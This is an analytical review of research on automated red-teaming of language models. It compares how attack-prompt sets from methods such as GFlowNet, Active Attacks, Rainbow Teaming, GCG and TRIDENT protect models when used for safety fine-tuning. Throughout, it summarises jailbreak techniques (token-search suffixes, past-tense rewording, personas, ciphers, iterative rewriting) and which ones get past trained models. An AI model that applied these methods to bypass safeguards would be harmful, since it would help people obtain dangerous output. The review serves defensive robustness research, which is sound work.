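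GFlowNet and Active Attacks also share the same starting attacker, number of queries and imitation stage. They differ in whether the target changes during training, so this pair is the closest to a controlled comparison in either study. However, their prompts differ in difficulty as well as variety. About 28% of Active Attacks prompts still succeeded against the model fine-tuned on the GFlowNet set, while only 0.2% of GFlowNet prompts succeeded against the model fine-tuned on the Active Attacks set. The benefit of fine-tuning on Active Attacks prompts could come from their variety, their difficulty, or both.

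Lee and colleagues found that ICL and SFT produce varied prompts that rarely work. In Yun and colleagues' test, the sets from both methods protected far less well than the collapsed REINFORCE set. A defender would have done better with a thousand near-copies of a few prompts that the target answers than with a thousand varied prompts that it already refuses.

GFlowNet attackers may vary a lot in quality between implementations, since Kwon and colleagues found only 17 unique attacks when they ran one. The 82.9% defence rate therefore comes from one version of the method.

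The abstract of *Active Attacks* reports a more dramatic comparison, in which the cross-attack success rate rises from 0.07% to 31.28%, or more than 400-fold. The first figure is the success rate of GFlowNet attacks on a Qwen model trained on Active Attacks prompts, and the second is that of Active Attacks prompts on a Qwen model trained on GFlowNet prompts. With three runs of 1,024 prompts, 0.07% is about two successes out of 3,072, and four successes would have halved the ratio. Averaged over the four targets, the rates are 0.24% and 28.1%, a ratio of about 117. Because the ratio depends heavily on a few successes, the absolute gap of roughly 28 points is a better summary.

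### Spillover from collapsed sets

These results also give an estimate of spillover. Before fine-tuning, the targets blocked 3.45% of GFlowNet attacks. After fine-tuning on the REINFORCE set, they blocked 62.85%. Since 96.55% of the attacks had got through to begin with, the spillover is

(62.85 − 3.45) / (100 − 3.45) = 0.615

or about 62%. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs.

| Attack set used for fine-tuning | REINFORCE attacks | PPO + Novelty attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
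|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 22% | 40% | 16% | 7% |
| REINFORCE | own | 79% | 62% | 38% |
| PPO + Novelty | 85% | own | 59% | 45% |
| GFlowNet | 93% | 80% | own | 68% |
| Active Attacks | 100% | 99% | 100% | own |

A spillover of 62% is close to the middle column of the coverage model, where a set covering one of ten kinds of attack gives a 64% defence rate. The results also fit the model's main prediction. Targets trained on the REINFORCE set blocked 99.98% of REINFORCE attacks but did much worse against the other sets, especially the Active Attacks set, which covers the most categories.

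Some of the high figures come from generators that produce similar attacks. On Qwen, REINFORCE and PPO + Novelty both produced attacks about breaking into networks, so protection against one should help with the other. But training on REINFORCE attacks also raised Qwen's defence rate against GFlowNet attacks from 9% to 88%, a spillover of 87%, even though the printed GFlowNet examples are about finding people. Learning to refuse questions about networks apparently taught the model to refuse questions about home addresses too. The spillover was smaller on the other targets, at about 60% on Llama and Mistral and 41% on Gemma.

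It isn't clear whether the model learned to recognise harmful intent more broadly or started refusing more of everything. Yun and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen scored almost the same as before on six general benchmarks, but exam questions and arithmetic problems don't look much like attacks, so they may not reveal excessive refusal. The attack sets also include some prompts that seem harmless, which makes blanket refusal plausible.

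The ICL set is a partial check on this. It also consists of 1,024 prompts paired with refusals, but its spillover to GFlowNet attacks is only 16%, so not every set of about a thousand refusals produces the larger effect. The check is only partial because the targets already refused nearly all the ICL prompts and had little left to learn from them.

Spillover from the REINFORCE set was roughly 5% in the first study and 62% in the second, most likely because the prompts differed. Lee and colleagues' attacker settled on a prompt that hardly worked on any other model, while the attacker in Yun and colleagues' study settled on a plain question about network access, which looks like many other harmful requests. Differences in the targets may also have contributed. If the prompts are the reason, a collapsed set can be nearly useless or fairly useful depending on which prompt the attacker settles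 on, and a developer can't choose that in advance. Variety would then help partly by reducing the risk of ending up with a nearly useless set.

### Runs that are all or nothing

Defence rates vary widely between runs, which the averages don't show. On Gemma 3 4B, the untuned model's defence rate against PPO + Novelty attacks has a mean of 33.30% and a standard deviation of 47.09. Three runs with defence rates of 0%, 0% and 100% would give 33.33% and 47.14, so the model almost certainly resisted nearly all attacks in one run and very few in the other two.

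After fine-tuning on the GFlowNet set, the mean defence rate is 66.67% with a standard deviation of 47.14, which matches three runs at 0%, 100% and 100%. The mean has doubled, but if the attacks that failed before fine-tuning still failed afterwards, only one run changed. In another run, a model trained on a supposedly varied set blocked none of a collapsed attacker's prompts.

Results like these occur when the test prompts are near-copies. If all 1,024 are roughly the same, the target tends to block all of them or none, and the test comes close to a single observation. Collapsed attackers therefore provide poor tests as well as poor training data. On Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuning on the ICL set raised the defence rate against PPO + Novelty attacks from 7% to 97%, but against Active Attacks prompts only from 14% to 26%. A small change to the model was enough to break the collapsed attack, as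 with the REINFORCE prompt in the first study.

With three runs, most of the differences between the older methods are uncertain. REINFORCE and PPO + Novelty differ by less than three points in the recalculated averages, which is too small to be meaningful given the noise. GFlowNet's lead over REINFORCE averages 19 points but ranges from 3 on Qwen to 36 on Gemma. On Gemma, GFlowNet-trained models have a mean defence rate of about 74% against Active Attacks prompts, with a standard deviation of 37 points.

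The result for Active Attacks is more reliable. Models fine-tuned on its set had a defence rate above 97% against every generator on every target, and the spread between runs was at most about 4 points. Noise of the size seen elsewhere in the study is unlikely to explain all 24 results.

### Reusing an attack set on larger models

Collecting attacks against a large model is expensive, so Yun and colleagues tested whether attack sets collected against a small model can protect a large one. They fine-tuned nine other models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.3 70B, on the sets collected against Qwen2.5 1.5B. They then tested those models with attacks from all the methods, which were also developed against Qwen2.5 1.5B.

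Here the older varied attacker loses its advantage.

| Attack set | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mean of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 76.4% | 64.5% | 75.3% |
| SFT | 76.0% | 64.2% | 75.6% |
| REINFORCE | 71.8% | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| PPO + Novelty | 73.1% | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| GFlowNet | 61.9% | 99.7% | 76.6% |
| Active Attacks | 98.0% | 99.3% | 98.6% |

The GFlowNet set did 14 points worse than the ICL set on Qwen2.5 14B, although ICL prompts rarely worked on the small model. It also did worse on four of the other eight models. Its slightly higher mean comes entirely from Llama 3.1 8B; without that model, GFlowNet averages 73.7% and ICL 76.7%. The standard deviations for the 14B model are 17 points for GFlowNet and 10 for ICL, so the GFlowNet set may not be worse, but there is no sign that it is better.

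One possible reason is that the larger models already refused many of the prompts that fooled the small one, and so learned little from them. The published results don't include the larger models' defence rates before fine-tuning, so it's hard to say how much any of the first five sets helped. The rates of 70% to 90% after fine-tuning could be mostly what those models started with.

Llama 3.2 3B was a target in both experiments, so its results give a rough idea of how much protection is lost when a model is trained on prompts collected against another model. Its average defence rate was 90.8% after training on GFlowNet prompts collected against it, but 56.2% after training on those collected against Qwen. The test attacks also differed, so part of the drop may come from a harder test. Active Attacks again gave the best results, with defence rates of at least 97% on all nine models, so its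 benefit isn't limited to the model it was built against.

### The judge and the style of attack

In these comparisons, Llama Guard, or a version of it, supplies both the reward for training the attackers and the scores for the repaired models. An attacker trained this way finds prompts that Llama Guard scores as harmful, including any that it scores wrongly. If the target then learns to refuse those prompts, the measured defence rate rises whether or not the original answers were dangerous. A wider search may find more kinds of classifier error as well as more kinds of harm. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the classifier limits their method and that real harm depends on context.

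Yun and colleagues repeated the attack stage with another classifier, HarmAug-Guard. Active Attacks again did better than GFlowNet, with a success rate of 87.35% against 82.03% and an average cosine distance of 0.53 against 0.47. However, the paper lists the same success rate and spread, 87.35% and 0.15, for an experiment with the default classifier, so one entry may be a copying mistake. The repeat also covers only the attacks. A stronger check would have a different classifier, or people, judge the fine-tuned models' answers.

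Nearly all the example prompts are plain, one-sentence requests, with no role-play, ciphers or long set-ups. Jailbreaks add text designed to get a harmful request past the model's training, and Lee and colleagues leave them to future work. A 99.7% defence rate is therefore limited evidence of robustness to other styles of attack. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, changing the tense of a request was enough to get past a model that refused nearly all direct requests. A model fine-tuned on Active Attacks prompts may have a similar weakness, since its training set covers many topics but few styles.

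## Whether variety or success rate of the attacks explains the result

Attackers built for variety often find more prompts that work, so their attack sets may train a target better because they contain more of its real failures. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026), an attacker first trained to imitate existing harmful prompts had a success rate of 8% against Gemma 3 4B. After GFlowNet training and a second imitation stage, its success rate was 79%, and the average similarity between its prompts had fallen from 0.62 to 0.54. If fine-tuning on the later prompts had produced a safer model than fine-tuning on the earlier ones, either the higher success rate or the greater variety could have been the reason.

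Success can also rise as variety falls, as in Tava's three runs, where the attacks narrowed while the median success rate during training rose from about 4% to 40%. Success matters for defence, since Yun and colleagues' varied but mostly ineffective ICL prompts protected less well than REINFORCE's near-copies. It is still unclear whether variety adds anything when success rates are equal.

### The Stable-GFlowNet experiment

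Kwon and colleagues ran a cross-attack test that includes two attackers with nearly equal success rates and very different variety. One is an ordinary GFlowNet attacker. The other is their own, Stable-GFlowNet, which avoids estimating the normalising constant by comparing prompts in pairs:

penalty = (log(*p*₁/*p*₂) − log(*r*₁/*r*₂))²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities the attacker gives two prompts, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their rewards. If the rewards are 0.9 and 0.3, the penalty is zero when the attacker writes the first prompt three times as often as the second, and about 1.2 when it writes them equally often. The method skips pairs whose rewards are within a factor of about 1.65, because such a small difference may be noise. It also withholds the reward from any prompt whose seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average. This filter rules out gibberish but allows an unusual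 word or two, and it accounts for much of the improvement. In a separate comparison, the filter alone raised the number of unique attacks from an ordinary GFlowNet attacker from 14 to 67, and adding the pairwise method raised it to 121.

The target was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and Llama Guard was again the judge. Each attacker generated 1,024 prompts. Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned four copies of the target, each on attacks from a different method: GFlowNet, Stable-GFlowNet, Jailbreak-R1 or Rainbow Teaming. All four training sets also included the two public collections of harmful prompts as base data. According to the main text, the training response to every prompt was the same refusal sentence.

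The table shows how often three of the attackers succeeded against each copy. The figures for working prompts come from a single run, and those for unique attacks are averages over three runs.

| Attack set used for fine-tuning | Working prompts | Unique attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Jailbreak-R1 attacks | Stable-GFlowNet attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | – | – | 93.75% | 7.36% | 92.55% |
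| Rainbow Teaming | 38 | 33 | 64.13% | 4.82% | 83.24% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 75 | 19.86% | 0.26% | 56.25% |
| GFlowNet | 962 | 18 | 4.69% | 2.96% | 22.53% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 134 | 0.03% | 0.55% | 0.75% |

No copy was trained on the base data alone, so the drop from the first row overstates what the attacks contributed. The Rainbow Teaming row limits how large the overstatement can be. That copy was also trained on the base data, and 83.24% of Stable-GFlowNet attacks still succeeded against it. Unless the Rainbow Teaming prompts made the copy more vulnerable, the base data can account for at most about 9 points of the drop in the last column.

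### Equal success, unequal variety

Against the untuned target, the GFlowNet attacker succeeded 93.75% of the time with 17.7 unique attacks, and the Stable-GFlowNet attacker succeeded 92.55% of the time with 134. The model trained on GFlowNet prompts let through 22.53% of Stable-GFlowNet attacks, while the model trained on Stable-GFlowNet prompts let through 0.03% of GFlowNet attacks, or about one prompt in total across three runs of 1,024. Success rate can't explain this gap, because the GFlowNet prompts gave less protection even though the GFlowNet attacker had a slightly higher success rate.

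Part of the gap may arise because each model was tested on the other attacker's prompts, and Stable-GFlowNet's prompts are harder to block. Prompts from a third attacker, Jailbreak-R1, are a fairer test. About 30 of its 1,024 prompts worked on the model trained with GFlowNet attacks, and about 6 worked on the model trained with Stable-GFlowNet attacks. Both counts are small, but the difference is several times the spread between runs.

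The Stable-GFlowNet set even protected against GFlowNet attacks better than the GFlowNet set did. A model trained on GFlowNet prompts let through 4.69% of new GFlowNet prompts, while the model trained on Stable-GFlowNet prompts let through 0.03%. If close resemblance between training and test prompts mattered most, the GFlowNet set should have given better protection.

This is good evidence that variety helps, but the GFlowNet set had nearly collapsed into a narrow range of prompts. Its prompts used only 78 different words in total, compared with 1,521 for Stable-GFlowNet, and half of the examples Kwon and colleagues print ask for a joke about some group of people. The more varied set may not contain many tactics either. All six of its printed examples ask for a catchy slogan, name or title, mostly for something fraudulent or illegal. Some of the benefit could therefore come from longer prompts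 and a wider vocabulary.

### A varied set that protected poorly

The model trained on Jailbreak-R1's set, which had 75 unique attacks, let through 56.25% of Stable-GFlowNet attacks. The model trained on GFlowNet's set, which had about a quarter as many unique attacks, let through only 22.53%. The number of unique attacks therefore can't be all that matters.

The attacker in *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) works differently from the others. It receives a specific harmful request, reasons about a strategy, and writes a disguised version of the request. It first learns from 2,000 worked examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for keeping to the request and for differing from other attempts, and only later for succeeding against targets that start with weakened safety training and become progressively harder.

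Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 87.5% against Qwen2.5 7B. The rate in Kwon and colleagues' test was 7.36%, probably more because the attacker was poorly matched to the target than because variety lowers success. They used the released model without retraining it, while the GFlowNet attackers were trained against the target itself. The two studies also judge success differently.

The defence may be weak because the Jailbreak-R1 set contains too few real failures. Kwon and colleagues appear to have trained only on prompts that worked. If so, the set held only about 79 different working prompts, compared with 962 in the GFlowNet set, though it wasn't full of prompts that the target already refused, as the ICL sets in the earlier studies were. The number of real failures may be even lower, since a second classifier, ShieldGemma, classified only 2.6% of Jailbreak-R1's prompts as successful,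 or about 27 out of 1,024. GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet kept success rates above 91% under the same classifier.

The other explanation is that related attackers write similar prompts. GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet start from the same small model and train against the same target and classifier, and both write short requests. Jailbreak-R1 writes paragraphs with an invented scenario, such as a report for a fictional security programme. Training on GFlowNet prompts may therefore have prepared the model better for a test made of GFlowNet-like prompts. The table gives this some support, since the Jailbreak-R1 set protected best against Jailbreak-R1's own attacks.

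Nearly all attacks from unrelated methods fail after any fine-tuning, so testing with them does little to separate these explanations. ICL attacks, for instance, succeeded 0.52% of the time on the GFlowNet-trained model and 0.72% on the Jailbreak-R1-trained one, a negligible difference.

### Rainbow Teaming's success rate

The Rainbow Teaming set is more informative. Of the four sets, it protected least against GFlowNet attacks, although its printed prompts are much like those of the two GFlowNet attackers: single sentences with openings such as "Compose a song about". If resemblance explained the results, this set should have protected against those attacks better than Jailbreak-R1's long scenarios did.

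That result is hard to interpret because the paper reports conflicting counts of successful prompts. Its main table gives Rainbow Teaming a success rate of 66.11% against the untuned target, or about 677 prompts. If that many prompts worked, the set's poor results would be strong evidence against the success-rate explanation. But the appendix counts only 38 successful prompts, or 3.7%.

The lower figure is almost certainly right. The main text describes Rainbow Teaming's success rate as low. It succeeded about 3% of the time against Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, and 2.3% under ShieldGemma. Its prompts also contained only 214 different words, yet 85% of their three-word sequences were distinct, which is easy to achieve with 38 short prompts and very hard with 677. Another table in the paper switches from percentages to fractions, so a slip here would not be surprising.

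With the correction, Rainbow Teaming supports the success-rate explanation. Its set had the fewest working prompts and gave the least protection. It barely worked even against its own attacker, whose new prompts still succeeded 1.76% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on any of the other three sets. Against attackers other than the one that generated the training set, sets with more working prompts always gave more protection in the table. The number of working prompts fails to explain only the large gap between GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet, whose counts are nearly equal.

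Kwon and colleagues' density-based count, which includes a group only when several similar prompts lie close together, is consistent with all of this. It gives 5 groups for Rainbow Teaming, 8 for Jailbreak-R1, 18 for GFlowNet and 81 for Stable-GFlowNet, and the methods rank in the same order by the protection they provide.

One would expect this if a target must see several working examples of each kind of attack before it learns to refuse that kind. The idea resembles the threshold in the coverage model, but the evidence is thin because it rests on four sets and a measure that happens to fit them. The Louvain algorithm, another method in the appendix, finds 78 groups for Jailbreak-R1 and 88 for Stable-GFlowNet, and by that measure variety explains very little. Changing the similarity threshold in greedy clustering doesn't resolve the question either, since Stable-GFlowNet's count keeps growing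 as the threshold rises while Jailbreak-R1's is capped at 79.

### Matching the success rate

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to holding the attacks' success rate constant. It compared the novelty-bonus attacker of Hong and colleagues with a version that made two changes. One of the two changes is that the attacker only has to reach a set level of harmfulness on average and earns nothing extra for scoring above it, which leaves more room to pursue variety.

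The second change is to the novelty bonus, which Hong and colleagues calculate by comparing each new prompt with the average of all earlier ones. After 10,000 prompts, one more near-copy lowers that average distance by at most about 0.0002, so an attacker that has found an unusual prompt can keep repeating it and collecting the bonus. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours, so the bonus almost disappears after 16 near-copies.

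They then adjusted the older attacker until its success rate was 69.2%, close to DiveR-CT's 68.6%. DiveR-CT's prompts had an average cosine distance of 0.391, compared with 0.363 for the older attacker's. The difference was larger on the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively distinct prompts a set contains. DiveR-CT scored 0.123, 46% higher than the older attacker's 0.084.

For fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues kept only successful prompts and paired each with one of 50 refusals. They added two ordinary instructions for every attack and used the same collection of instructions each time, so the attack sets were also equal in size. A third set came from plain reinforcement learning, whose prompts had an average distance of only 0.031. With success and size held equal, models trained on more varied attacks were better at resisting harmful prompts from three outside collections. Models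 trained on DiveR-CT's attacks resisted best, followed by those trained on the novelty-bonus set and then the plain reinforcement-learning set.

This is the most direct evidence for variety so far, but it has serious weaknesses. The target is a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions, which is far weaker than a modern chat model. The safety results appear only as a chart. The classifier is also easy to fool. It scored an exchange about Christians eating "stupidly-shaped bread" at 98%, and one that began with the question of whether cows are unethical at 73%.

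The success rates match only under that classifier. When Zhao and colleagues scored the attacks with a second classifier, DiveR-CT's attacks succeeded more often than those of the attackers it had matched under the first. Its set may therefore have contained more prompts that drew harmful answers, as well as more varied prompts, and the matching was supposed to remove that difference in success.

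*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem because it controlled the requests but not the attacks' success rate. It disguised the same group of harmful requests in three ways: all in the past tense, all with a rewriting method called ReNeLLM, or with a mix of six tactics. Llama 3.1 8B was safest after training on the mix, which did best on six of seven tests and tied on the other.

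But Wu and colleagues added a disguise to the mixed set only if it got past Llama 3.1 8B, and they didn't filter the single-tactic sets this way. Prompts from the full mixed collection succeeded 81% of the time against the related Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for past-tense prompts and 34% for ReNeLLM. Training on the mixed set even protected better against one collection of past-tense questions than training on the past-tense set, with attack success rates of 3% and 12%. More potent examples could explain that result, but variety alone would not obviously explain it. The largest gap was on prompts that had the model adopt a persona, which succeeded 9% of the time after training on the mixed set and 49% and 36% after training on the others. Only the mixed set included that tactic.

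No study appears to have compared attack sets on a modern chat model that differ in variety but have similar success rates according to an independent judge. Kwon and colleagues already have attackers suited to this comparison. In their tests of individual components, two versions had success rates of 85.8% and 82.9% but found 67 and 108 unique attacks. Both used the same fluency filter, so they differed less than the two main attackers did. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the target on an equal number of successful prompts from each version would be a much cleaner test of variety, but the published results for these versions cover only the attacks, not fine-tuning on them.

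## Training on attack collections built for breadth

Some researchers decide in advance which topics, styles or wordings an attack collection should cover, then generate prompts to match. Models fine-tuned on these collections become harder to attack, but several of the studies compare them only with the same model before fine-tuning. That comparison can't show whether the improvement came from the variety of the prompts or from other aspects of the training.

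### A model trained against one attack

The case for breadth draws heavily on R2D2, a model trained against a single automated attack, GCG. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a common benchmark for attacks and defences and used it to test R2D2. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later got past the same model by changing the tense of requests. GCG adds text to a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens in that text to make the model more likely to begin its answer with a chosen phrase, such as an agreement to help. The added text usually ends up as gibberish.

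Finding one GCG prompt takes about 20 minutes on a high-end chip. To save time, Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 prompts and went on improving them as the model changed. Each of the 500 training steps went as follows:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and run five more steps of GCG on each, against the current model.
2. Train the model to make the chosen phrase less likely and one fixed refusal more likely.
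3. In the same update, train it on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.

R2D2's training restarted a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the prompts varied. R2D2 was therefore trained on several hundred different prompts, but all came from one method. The run took 128 chip-hours, whereas finding 4,000 attacks from scratch would have taken about 1,300.

The closest comparison is Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model and conversation data. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on the benchmark's 400 text requests. Spillover is again the share of previously successful attacks that the trained model blocks.

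| Attack | How it works | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for a string of tokens | 69.5% | 5.5% | own |
| Zero-shot | A language model writes prompts without examples | 60.0% | 7.2% | 88% |
| Human jailbreaks | People write a set-up for the request | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | A program evolves hand-written set-ups | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| Few-shot | A language model imitates earlier prompts | 62.0% | 43.5% | 30% |
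| PAP | A language model makes the request persuasive | 32.9% | 24.3% | 26% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request after each refusal | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | Like PAIR, but follows several lines of attack at once | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

Mazeika and colleagues note that R2D2 did worst against methods unlike GCG, and suggest that training may need several diverse attacks. But human jailbreaks are also very unlike GCG's gibberish, and R2D2 blocked most of them. Whether an attack leaves the harmful request intact may matter more. GCG, AutoDAN and most human jailbreaks keep the request's wording and put other text around it, while PAIR, TAP and PAP reword it. R2D2 may have learned to detect a plainly worded harmful request surrounded by other text. That would also explain its weakness to requests reworded in the past tense with nothing added. The zero-shot attack fits this explanation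 less well, since a language model writes those prompts too.

PAIR and TAP also adapt to the model they attack, but that is probably not the main reason they succeed. TAP prompts carried over from another model still worked on R2D2 54.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% on Zephyr.

R2D2's protection was also uneven without an attack. It complied with 1% of the benchmark's standalone harmful requests, but with 48% of the harmful requests that came with a supporting passage, such as a voter's personal details followed by a request for a misleading email to that voter. Zephyr complied with 83% and 86%, respectively.

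The comparison isn't exact, because Zephyr's developers also trained it on preferences between pairs of answers, and R2D2 had no such stage. More importantly, Mazeika and colleagues didn't train a second model on several attacks, so their suggestion remained untested. Llama 2 7B Chat, whose safety training drew on attacks written by people, shows roughly the opposite pattern from R2D2, with GCG succeeding 32.5% of the time and PAIR and TAP 9.3% each. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to the attack data alone, but it is what one would expect if models are best protected against the kinds of attack used in their training.

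### Filling a grid, then attacking again

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) organized attack prompts in a grid of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, by ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. In each round, the method picks a prompt at random and a different cell, usually one whose current prompt is weak. A language model rewrites the chosen prompt to fit that cell's category and then its style. The model under attack answers the new prompt, and another language model compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The cell keeps whichever prompt led to the more harmful answer. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2 7B Chat.

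A full grid doesn't guarantee variety, because small variations of one strong prompt can fill many cells. To prevent this, Samvelyan and colleagues discard the roughly 24% of rewrites that are too close in wording to their parent prompts. Without this filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of word overlap between prompts nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.79.

The fine-tuning experiment used 15 grids containing 1,500 attack prompts in total, with 12 grids for training and three for testing. The larger Llama 2 70B Chat wrote the refusals. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate on the 300 test prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt, as judged by GPT-4, and from 95% to 0.7% as judged by Llama Guard.

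These prompts are held out only in a weak sense, because they fill the same 100 cells as the training prompts and the same language model wrote them against the same target. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran the full search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid worked. That is a large improvement on the 92% before fine-tuning, but far above the 0.3% for the held-out prompts. This second search, too, used only the ten styles that the model had trained on.

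They also tested PAIR, which wasn't part of the training. Its success rate on another benchmark, JailbreakBench, fell from 14% to 0%, but the rate was already low before fine-tuning. The 14% appears to come from 14 prompts that Llama Guard classified as successful, covering 11 of the benchmark's 100 harmful behaviours. The benchmark's own classifier counted only one success before fine-tuning.

The only comparison model is Llama 2 7B Chat before fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from variety. Fine-tuning on 1,200 prompts from grids built without the wording filter would have been a natural control, because those prompts are less varied and slightly more successful.

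Samvelyan and colleagues expected that repeating the cycle of attack and fine-tuning would make the model even more robust. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, ran two such rounds with a more open-ended attacker. For each of Llama Guard's fourteen hazard categories, they gave Gemma 3 27B only the written definition and had it write thousands of prompts. A prompt counted as a success only if all five of the target's sampled answers were harmful and the prompt shared few word pairs with earlier successes. They paired the successful prompts with refusals, fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters on the pairs, and attacked it again.

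| Rounds of fine-tuning | Success, original attacker | Success, retrained attacker | Topics found by retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 48.4% | 321 |
| 1 | 17.5% | 42.1% | 302 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 39.4% | 306 |

The retrained attacker learns from its successes and failures against the latest version of the target. Hu and colleagues remove near-duplicates from its training data so that it doesn't settle on the most common tricks. The last column gives the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per category. After two rounds, the success rate had fallen by about a third for the original attacker and a fifth for the retrained one. The number of topics barely changed, so the fine-tuning had not confined the remaining weaknesses to a few topics.

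These gains are much smaller than the fall from 92% to 39% in the grid experiment. The rates aren't directly comparable, because a grid keeps only the best prompt in each cell, while Hu and colleagues count successes among everything the attacker writes. The models and refusals differ too. But the gains may be smaller partly because Gemma could use any style, while the grid attacker had to return to styles the model had already seen. Hu and colleagues also have no collapsed attack set for comparison, so their result is better evidence of the limits of broad collections than of whether breadth helps.

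### Novelty above a threshold

The DiveR-CT experiment does compare a varied attack set with less varied ones. Zhao and colleagues enforce their harmfulness threshold through a penalty. For the version used in fine-tuning, the quantity to maximise is, in simplified form,

novelty reward − *λ* × (0.7 − average harmfulness score)

During training, the weight *λ* rises while the average is below 0.7, which increases the attacker's penalty for falling short. With *λ* at 5, for example, an average of 0.6 carries a penalty of 0.5. Once the average passes 0.7, *λ* shrinks towards zero and the attacker is rewarded mainly for novelty. In practice, the average repeatedly fell below the threshold and recovered. Zhao and colleagues think these swings helped, because an attacker returning to harmful prompts had an incentive to produce them on new topics.

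This is by most standards the fairest comparison between broad and narrower collections. Each of the three attack sets had about 26,000 prompts, and all used the same refusals. The test prompts came from outside collections, so no attacker had an advantage from being tested on its own style.

The plain reinforcement-learning set is a weak baseline for DiveR-CT. Its prompts had a success rate of 88.5%, compared with 69% for the other two sets, but the printed examples are nearly all one crude question about anatomy. The answers are confused rather than dangerous, yet the classifier rated some of them 99% unsafe. Fine-tuning on thousands of copies of that question teaches a model to refuse something that hardly needs refusing. The set's poor results may therefore be due as much to the classifier's mistake as to repetition. The novelty-bonus set is a better baseline, so DiveR-CT's advantage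 over it is the more important result.

DiveR-CT's novelty reward can widen the range of topics, but only among those that its classifier scores as harmful. Most of the printed prompts ask for jokes, slogans or lyrics insulting some group, and much of their variety is in how they request the insult. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the classifier with Llama Guard 2, which covers more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT also found prompts about cyberattacks, but the two rival methods did not. DiveR-CT again found more varied prompts than the rival methods when attacking Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, but Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned only the GPT-2 model.

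### Equal samples from seven collections

Wu and colleagues designed TRIDENT to vary wording, malicious intent and jailbreak tactic. A language model with its safeguards removed writes scenarios for each of Llama Guard's fourteen hazard categories, invents characters who fit them, and then invents people those characters might know. It then writes harmful requests in each character's voice, since a corrupt politician and a hacker would want different things and ask for them differently. Wu and colleagues discard requests that Llama Guard classifies as harmless and those worded too similarly to earlier ones.

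The result is TRIDENT-Core, a set of 26,311 requests without jailbreak tactics. TRIDENT-Edge, with 18,773 prompts, adds disguises from six jailbreak methods, including ciphers, code and translation into less common languages.

Wu and colleagues measured how evenly the requests cover different harms by sorting them into 100 kinds of malicious intent and calculating the entropy of the distribution. A set spread evenly over 2^*H* kinds has an entropy of *H* bits, so TRIDENT-Core's 6.21 bits is equivalent to about 74 equally common kinds. Six existing collections scored between 5.08 and 5.56 bits, equivalent to 34 to 47 kinds.

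In the main comparison, a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on 3,000 prompts from each collection, TRIDENT-Edge and the six others. One of the six, which the paper calls WildBreak, consists of prompts from WildJailbreak, whose developers collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations. GPT-4o mini graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

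Wu and colleagues report that TRIDENT-Edge lowered the attack success rate by 20% compared with WildBreak, the best of the six. This must be a relative reduction, because the WildBreak model's rate averaged just 10.4% over the seven published tests. The TRIDENT-Edge model averaged 7.3%, which is 3 percentage points, or 30%, lower. When three human raters graded the models' answers, the average was 10.0% for WildBreak and 7.9% for TRIDENT-Edge. That is 2 points, or 21%, lower, close to the reported figure.

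The tests also differ in how closely they resemble TRIDENT-Edge's training data. One consists of prompts from TRIDENT-Edge. Two others are public collections that Wu and colleagues rewrote in the past tense or with personas, which are two of TRIDENT-Edge's six tactics. HarmBench, StrongReject and SC-Safety, a Chinese collection, have no such connection. The table gives the average attack success rate for each group. The seventh test counts only towards the overall average, because its prompts come from four of the rival collections.

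| Attack set | All seven tests | Three tests related to TRIDENT-Edge | Three unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 56.7% | 26.3% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.7% | 50.0% | 19.3% |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.6% | 25.3% | 15.0% |
| WildChat | 16.6% | 22.0% | 12.7% |
| AttaQ | 13.0% | 21.3% | 8.0% |
| AART | 12.4% | 20.0% | 8.3% |
| WildBreak | 10.4% | 14.3% | 7.3% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 7.3% | 10.0% | 6.3% |

On the unrelated tests, TRIDENT-Edge's lead over WildBreak shrinks to one point. AttaQ does slightly better than TRIDENT-Edge on HarmBench, WildBreak does slightly better on SC-Safety, and both do on StrongReject. By the human raters' grades, though, TRIDENT-Edge comes first on all three tests, with an average of 5.7%, compared with 8.0% for AttaQ and 9.3% for WildBreak. With no repeated runs reported, differences of this size are hard to interpret.

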